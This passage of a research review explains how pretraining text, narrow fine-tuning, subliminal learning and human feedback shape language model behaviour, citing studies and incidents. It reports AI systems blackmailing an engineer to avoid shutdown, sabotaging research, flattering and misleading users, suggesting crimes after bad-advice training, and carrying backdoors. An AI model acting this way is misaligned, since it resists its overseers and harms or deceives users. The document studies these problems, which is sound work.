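| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% are weak evidence of bad intentions. Those models may not have learned anything consistent about what an AI assistant would do. The good examples had a much clearer effect, which extended to the scenarios the researchers had held back. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model has little basis for choosing if its training text never shows an AI facing such a choice.

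#### How much survived later training

All four models then received the same training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

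More relevant feedback might have closed the gap between 9% and 34%. The safety examples in the later training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The study also omitted reinforcement learning, which the leading developers use heavily. The results therefore don't rule out that preference data can correct what a model learned in pretraining.

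Including the documents mattered more than when the model saw them. A model that saw about 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after later training, compared with 13.2% for one that saw ten times as many throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model. The method lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of that drop was chance.

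In these scenarios, a model picks between two written options, which is very different from acting in a real system. But they show that even when a developer pays for excellent preference data, the model still picks up expectations from a corpus that nobody wrote for training models, much as reward models inherit biases from pretraining.

### Flawed answers that change behaviour elsewhere

The synthetic documents described AI behaviour openly, but demonstrations of a narrow task can also change a model's general conduct. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect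 was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, with incorrect answers that another copy of GPT-4o had written. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not change in this way. Training on subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

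#### When the user gives an innocent reason

Betley and colleagues ran a control to test whether the broad change in behaviour came from the insecure code itself or from what the code implied about whoever wrote it. They kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The change in behaviour largely disappeared.

A simplified calculation shows why the request could matter. Suppose a helpful programmer would insert a security flaw into code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 90% of the time. The malicious programmer is 90 times more likely to produce each flawed answer, so each one is evidence of malice. If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both programmers would supply it 90% of the time, and the answer is no evidence of malice. Training favors internal changes that make the examples more probable, although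 the neural network doesn't carry out this calculation. Acting like a malicious character makes unexplained flaws more probable, and it also affects answers on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that fits this explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did with preference data, to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They then looked for features that had become more active after training on bad advice. One of the most influential, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made it produce malicious responses, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced their misaligned behaviour, so the feature seems to help cause that behaviour.

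Other work also suggests that many kinds of bad behaviour share a mechanism. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified parameters involved in one kind of harm. Disabling them before fine-tuning often reduced emergent misalignment from training on a different kind. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the role of framing without training, by putting harmful answers into the prompt. The answers raised broadly harmful behaviour by about 30 percentage points more when presented as the model's own earlier replies than when presented as evidence about someone else.

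#### Where the effect weakens

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs. Giving an innocent reason for the flaws also only partly prevents misalignment in some models. In a study of open models by Dickson, training on the educational version produced less misalignment than training on the unexplained flaws, but the models were still more misaligned than before training.

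Misalignment caused by narrow harmful training data is easy to repair, as far as tests can detect. After training a model on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the resulting misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. However, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not prevent the problem. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on narrow harmful data, and all became more broadly misaligned.

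The evidence suggests that careless contractors' mistakes in the demonstrations a developer collects would rarely have this effect. In most of these experiments, researchers instructed a model to write wrong answers, so nearly every example was wrong. When correct and incorrect answers were mixed, the result depended on the share that were wrong. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the starting model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

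Judgements can have the same effect as training text. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader that rewarded incorrect advice in one field. The model received only a score for each answer, with no examples to imitate, but it still became misaligned on unrelated questions. Some of its written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". A human rater who rewards bad answers of one kind may therefore also affect how the model behaves on other questions.

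### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the training text shows no sign of what the model will learn from it. This differs from emergent misalignment, where a reader can see that the training answers are bad.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, called the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. After this training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

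#### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why this can happen if the teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version is short. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

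$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product on the right is never negative, so the step can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The student reduces its error on number lists by becoming a little more like the teacher in general, and the teacher's weights also encode its preference for cats. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to changes in the weights, and the guarantee no longer applies. The argument covers only a single small step and doesn't show how strong the trait will be.

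Researchers have looked for more detailed explanations in the numbers or inside the student. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Excluding these tokens from training removes most of the effect. The same paper describes evidence that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this, because traits that researchers couldn't induce by adding such a vector also didn't pass to students.

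#### When the transfer fails

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. With the best size of add-on, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. With a much larger add-on, it did so in only 10%, and when they trained all the model's weights, the effect disappeared. Removing the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training also cut the rate from 50% to 13%.

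These results led Nief and colleagues to call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a counterexample in Pythia, a much smaller model (160 million parameters). A preference passed to the student even though they trained all its weights. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA in some models, although LoRA's settings strongly affect the result in others.

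Tang and colleagues also tested which parts of the starting point have to match. They trained many students with different settings, along with control students that learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical size of the gain in those cases.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
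|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point thus helps a great deal but is not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between larger Qwen and OLMo models. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that favored cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. But an experiment with a handful of students could easily miss an effect as small and irregular as the one in the last row of the table.

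Results also conflict on whether the order of the numbers matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This retained 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Models evidently carry the signal in different ways, so no single method of cleaning the data is sure to remove it.

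Testing the teacher isn't a complete safeguard either. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference by training them on documents. Teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts of the preference, depending on where in the documents it appeared.

Most of these studies concern favourite animals, which matter little in themselves. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that such experiments can't show whether the student comes to prefer the animal or only mentions it more readily. The same paper cites work in which backdoors, hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, also passed to students. If contractors secretly submit text from a chatbot closely related to the model in training, the model might pick up the chatbot's traits even if every answer is checked for errors.

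### Training on reasons

Emergent misalignment suggests that models learn from what an answer implies about its author's motives. Anthropic has tried to use this by training its Claude models on text that states good motives. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports the results. The main tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Earlier Claude models sometimes did these things, for example blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

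The researchers first generated situations resembling the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to only 15%. Choosing responses by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers believe that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising proper conduct in such situations.

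They then had the model write its responses under an extra instruction, for instance to be transparent and think carefully about its role, and removed the instruction before training. The model still did the right thing in every example, but it more often explained the ethical considerations behind its choice. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

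A different dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. The model trained on it also behaved better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the tests. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

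The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the tone, caution or general quality of the answers. A stricter comparison would use pairs of responses that recommend the same action in the same manner, with and without the explanation. The results do establish that showing the correct action is not enough, since every response in the weakest dataset showed it.

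#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think the original bad behaviour came mostly from pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted largely of ordinary chat, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had read about AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Tice and colleagues proposed the same mechanism, which is observed here in a commercial model.

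As a remedy, Anthropic trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers believe it matters that the characters showed good psychological health, such as by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. They aren't certain, and accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

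The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage Tice and colleagues had not tested. The models trained on the documents stayed ahead of one that wasn't, and continued to improve. But Anthropic ran this test with training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't show what would happen if the rewards favoured other behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

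Models wrote nearly all of this text, including the stories, conversations and revisions, while people wrote the constitution and the instructions for generating examples. People therefore influence the trained model through a few pages instead of thousands of judgements, so the quality of those pages is unusually important.

Anthropic applied these methods to its production models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and that model never misbehaved in these tests. But it received many other changes at the same time, so the controlled experiments are better evidence for the methods than its score. A perfect score can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the tests.

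OpenAI has stated a related goal but has not yet published comparable results. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised its description of how models should behave around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. The company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and will share results later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

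## What released systems show

People sometimes notice an odd habit in a model after it already has millions of users, and its developer has to work backwards to find the cause. None of the cases below includes a controlled comparison with a model trained without the suspected feedback. The evidence ranges from an internal audit of rewards to a coincidence in timing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

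OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

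OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and gave one main cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second statement, on 2 May, is more detailed and less certain. It states outright that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

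OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its rewards, but an invented example shows how an added reward can cancel a safeguard. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 1 point above. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall, but at 40% it scores 0.1 points higher. If the base policy flatters users 30% of the time, optimisation at strength 5 would lower that rate to 14% with the 20% weight and raise it to 41% with the 40% weight.

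The release checks missed the problem. Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials track, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward used, so a model trained to earn approval would tend to do well on them whether or not its advice had improved. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

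OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a release even when the numbers looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version first.

There is strong evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic, because the behaviour appeared with the update and OpenAI dealt with it by restoring the old model. The evidence that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed is much weaker. The link is plausible, since people rate flattery highly in experiments and models trained on simulated users' approval have learned to mislead them. But restoring the old model removed every change at once, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates their effects.

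### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic has studied the same kind of rating in its own product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Claude Opus 4.5 classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

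About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs. Most often, Claude validated something the user already believed, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that had received a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. These users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs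 still gave above-average ratings. Ratings can miss these harms because users may give a thumbs-up before they send a message they later regret, or may never discover that a belief is false.

The study can't show that users preferred a harmful answer to a better one, because they rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative. People who seek validation may also be more generous raters, and Anthropic notes that users who give ratings may not be representative. The classifier adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate", the boundary used in the ratings analysis.

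Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favoured disempowering ones, as users had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers with the highest rewards did not much change the share that were disempowering. This reward model therefore neither discouraged such answers nor favoured them as strongly as raw user ratings might.

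None of this shows that Claude's behaviour came from its feedback. Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who gave ratings or what they discussed. The study is better evidence of what a developer would risk by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, as OpenAI did.

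### Words that models overuse

In abstracts on PubMed, a biomedical research database, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in early 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words that had suddenly become common in abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. The words were much rarer in the scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia text the researchers checked, so ordinary pretraining text did not seem to explain the overuse.

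Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the stage of training responsible for word overuse. They had two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The first version had only been pretrained, while the second had also had later training, including DPO. The second version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the first. It used 814 words significantly more often than the first did, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the original abstracts.

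The later version had also learned from demonstrations and received safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that neither is known to cause overused words, but *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It examined open models with a published copy from each training stage, and found that answers became more alike mainly during training on demonstrations. When asked to pick a word, the pretrained version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity". The word appeared after training on demonstrations, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Picking a word is very different from writing an abstract, but the result shows that a model can learn a stock word before any preference training.

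#### Do raters like these words?

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer text with more of these overused words. They recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in lower-income countries. Each choice was between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject. After the researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

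The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its main test treats all choices as independent, even though each participant made up to 20. A second analysis accounts for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. The paper reports this second result as significant because it compares the preference with zero instead of 50%.

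Even a real preference of this size would explain only part of the overuse. Optimisation would multiply the odds of the abstract with more of these words by 1.6 at strength 5 and by 2.6 at strength 10, but "underscore" became 29 times more common. Llama's raters may have had stronger preferences than these participants, or several rounds of training may have compounded a small preference. However, when the abstract with more overused words included "nuanced", one of the words whose use had grown most, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time.

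#### The raters' English

A popular explanation for models' overuse of "delve" is that developers hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common in formal English. Juzek and Ward (2024) checked a collection of regional Englishes and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially frequent. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the collection had only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in PubMed in 2020, so if a variety used it five times as often, a sample of that size would contain only about three examples.

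The experiments with judges don't settle the question either. The 2025 study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, and the researchers removed every abstract containing "delve". In a smaller experiment for the 2024 paper, participants in India tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. But by then they may have associated the word with AI, and the raters of early models could not have made that association.

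Haste could have the same effect as dialect if hurried raters, wherever they grew up, take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. Raters' age could also matter, since they tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

The pattern also extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists "emphasize" as the second most overused word in English, with 5,180 uses in the model's text and 16 in the human text. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the same research found an overused verb of this type in 24 of the 34 languages. An explanation based on a regional dialect of English doesn't directly predict this, although a preference learned from mostly English feedback might carry over to other languages. The dialect explanation remains possible but unsupported, while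 the case for preference training in general is stronger but still circumstantial.

### How goblins spread from one personality setting

OpenAI could examine its own rewards and training data when its models began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy". Answers in this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in them as in other answers.

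The Nerdy setting's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. The reward may have favoured playful answers that happened to include these creatures, but the model could learn the words either way.

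OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. This is possibly because the same network produces both kinds of answer. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds in both, the word's probability grows by about the same factor in both. For example, if the probability rose from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 in Nerdy answers, it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000 in the others. A reward applied only to Nerdy answers would not reverse the increase in the others.

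The habit could also pass to later models, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as demonstrations for training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

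OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

This is the best-documented of these cases, because OpenAI found the preference in a particular reward and watched the habit grow during training. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without that reward, so it is unclear how much of the increase the reward caused. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the judgements behind the reward. The case is good evidence that a narrow reward can have broad effects, but it doesn't show that human raters prefer references to goblins.

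### Grok's political answers

The evidence is much thinner for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. CBS News, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that xAI told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The instructions also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. They could affect many ratings, but the report doesn't show how tutors applied them or what Grok learned from them.

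The New York Times repeatedly gave Grok questions from an ideology survey (FlowingData, 2025). By 11 July 2025, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If xAI intended a general move to the right, it only partly succeeded.

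A change in Grok's system prompt is a more direct explanation for the July changes than the tutors' ratings. Lucas Hansen, an expert quoted in Fortune (2025), attributed the rightward shift to this change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

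A new system prompt takes effect immediately, while new instructions to raters affect a model only after the developer has trained it on the resulting ratings. The timing therefore suggests that the prompt was the main cause of the sudden change. The instructions given to tutors may still have had a slower effect, but none of these reports compares versions of Grok trained with and without them.

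### What outsiders can't check

Even a developer may struggle to find the cause of a habit in its own model. OpenAI says a ChatGPT update often combines many small adjustments that it has tested separately. Testing each adjustment alone could easily miss a problem that appears only when several are combined. Ten adjustments that can each be included or left out give 1,024 combinations, and training a large model on every one would be far too expensive. Training without one suspected reward would be more manageable.

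Companies also choose which investigations to publish, so the published cases can't show how often feedback goes wrong. Users had already complained about flattery and goblins, which gave OpenAI a reason to explain them. A slight bias in medical or political advice might affect more people without anyone noticing, and a developer that found one would have less reason to announce it.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they study open models whose developers publish the intermediate training stages. But those models may not share the commercial model's habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". It appeared 0.94 times per 10,000 characters in human writing and between 2.4 and 8.7 times in commercial models' writing. The rate stayed below 0.5 in ten of the 12 open versions tested, which included models trained on demonstrations and with DPO. These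 smaller models' published training stages did not reproduce the commercial models' habit, so studying them is unlikely to reveal where it came from.

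## Studies of people teaching machines

Training methods treat a person's feedback as a measure of how good an answer or action was. Researchers can test this assumption by having people teach a program that learns while they watch and recording every reward they give. Most of these experiments use virtual dogs, robots or simple games instead of language models.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it. He pictured the child's mind as a notebook with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Language models differ from this picture because they learn most of what they know in pretraining, before anyone gives them feedback.

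### Feedback as a judgement of the last action

In standard reinforcement learning, a program tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so it may accept a low reward now to earn more later. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that a person's feedback needs different treatment because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. For example, someone teaching a car to drive will object when it drifts towards a barrier, without waiting for a crash.

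Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$, and then chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$$

TAMER does not account for praise that might follow later. After each piece of feedback, it corrects its prediction to better match what the trainer gave. If the trainer gives no feedback, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. When the program acts several times a second, TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over the last few actions to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

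As in RLHF, a model of the person's judgements can guide the program when the person is absent. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tested an early version of this approach on Tetris. The program cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, reaching that level about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. The comparison measures early progress, not the best score a program can eventually reach.

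Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the program improved, so they chose a learning method that could adapt as the trainers' feedback changed. They had not tested this suspicion, which later proved important.

### What players tried to say with a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could only send a reward between −1 and 1, for the situation in general or for a particular object. All but one succeeded. A software error interrupted four players, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

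The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many players also used them as guidance. Of the 18 players, 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. This was not a step in the recipe, so the researchers concluded that players were asking Sophie to use the object next. Sophie's algorithm had no way to treat rewards as guidance, so it credited them to Sophie's last action. Suppose Sophie has just put down a spoon it still needs, and the player rewards the bowl. At the game's learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 raises the estimated value of putting down the spoon from 0 to 0.3.

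Players also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Players may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them. This generosity can inflate scores and thumbs-up ratings given to individual outputs, but not comparisons between outputs.

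The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to give less feedback over time. Players reported realising that their feedback was working, even though the improvement appeared only when Sophie started a new attempt. Many also tried rewarding particular objects, but stopped when they noticed that this made no special difference.

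Thomaz and colleagues planned to let Sophie undo an action after a negative reward, so that players could see a response. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short summary of the project, also recommends showing what the robot intends to do next, for example through its gaze. It reports that an agent designed around people's teaching habits learned faster and more effectively, but gives no figures.

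### Praise as a message

Sophie's players were using rewards to communicate. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues directly tested whether people teach this way by looking for feedback that makes sense as a message but fails as an incentive.

#### The learner that never arrives

Suppose an owner gives a dog +1 for each step towards a house and 0 for each step back, and the lesson ends at the door. If the path is four steps long, walking straight to the house earns 4, while walking back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, so a learner that maximises total praise never goes in.

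Most programs value later rewards less, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Let a reward one step later be worth $\gamma$ times as much as one now. A dog one step from the door can enter and earn 1, or step back and forth forever and earn

$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The second option is better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. It is worth 4.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.75$, the value in Sophie's algorithm. The owner can fix this by giving −1 for each step back, which makes a round trip worthless, or by giving the reward only at the door.

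The owner's original feedback works well for learners that interpret it differently. TAMER would step forward every time, because forward earns 1 and back earns 0. Another learner could treat praise as evidence of what the owner wants. Suppose it assumes that owners praise 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones, and starts with even odds that stepping forward is correct. One word of praise raises the probability to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. Further praise adds almost nothing, so this learner has no reason to step back to earn more.

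#### How people taught the dogs

In the first experiment, 39 people watched dogs make single moves on a grid of nine squares, with a path, a garden and a house. They responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock to a few treats. Of the 39, 36 gave feedback that would reward a dog for walking in at least one loop. In a second group of 80, loops were about as common among people who could give only physical rewards and punishments as among those who could only praise or scold, so the loops were not due to people treating praise as a message and treats as payment.

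The participants used feedback in different ways. About 15 marked each move as right or wrong. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. TAMER would have trouble learning from the second group, because equal praise in both directions does not favor moving forward.

Another 180 people taught dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, while others tried to maximise their reward. After ten short rounds, all of them mostly stayed on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence consistently entered the house. People did not reduce their praise when a dog exploited it. Among the reward-maximisers, the dogs that could plan ahead were the hardest to teach, because they were better at finding loops of actions that earned a net reward. Two further experiments with 180 people each, one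 of which replaced the dogs with children, gave similar results.

The reward-maximising dogs were teachable in principle, since a simulated teacher that gave rewards only at the house and punished wrong turns succeeded with every type of learner. Human teachers might also adapt with more time. In another experiment, 41 people taught a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. After seven perfect rounds, people's total reward for one six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero, although they still praised the correct steps.

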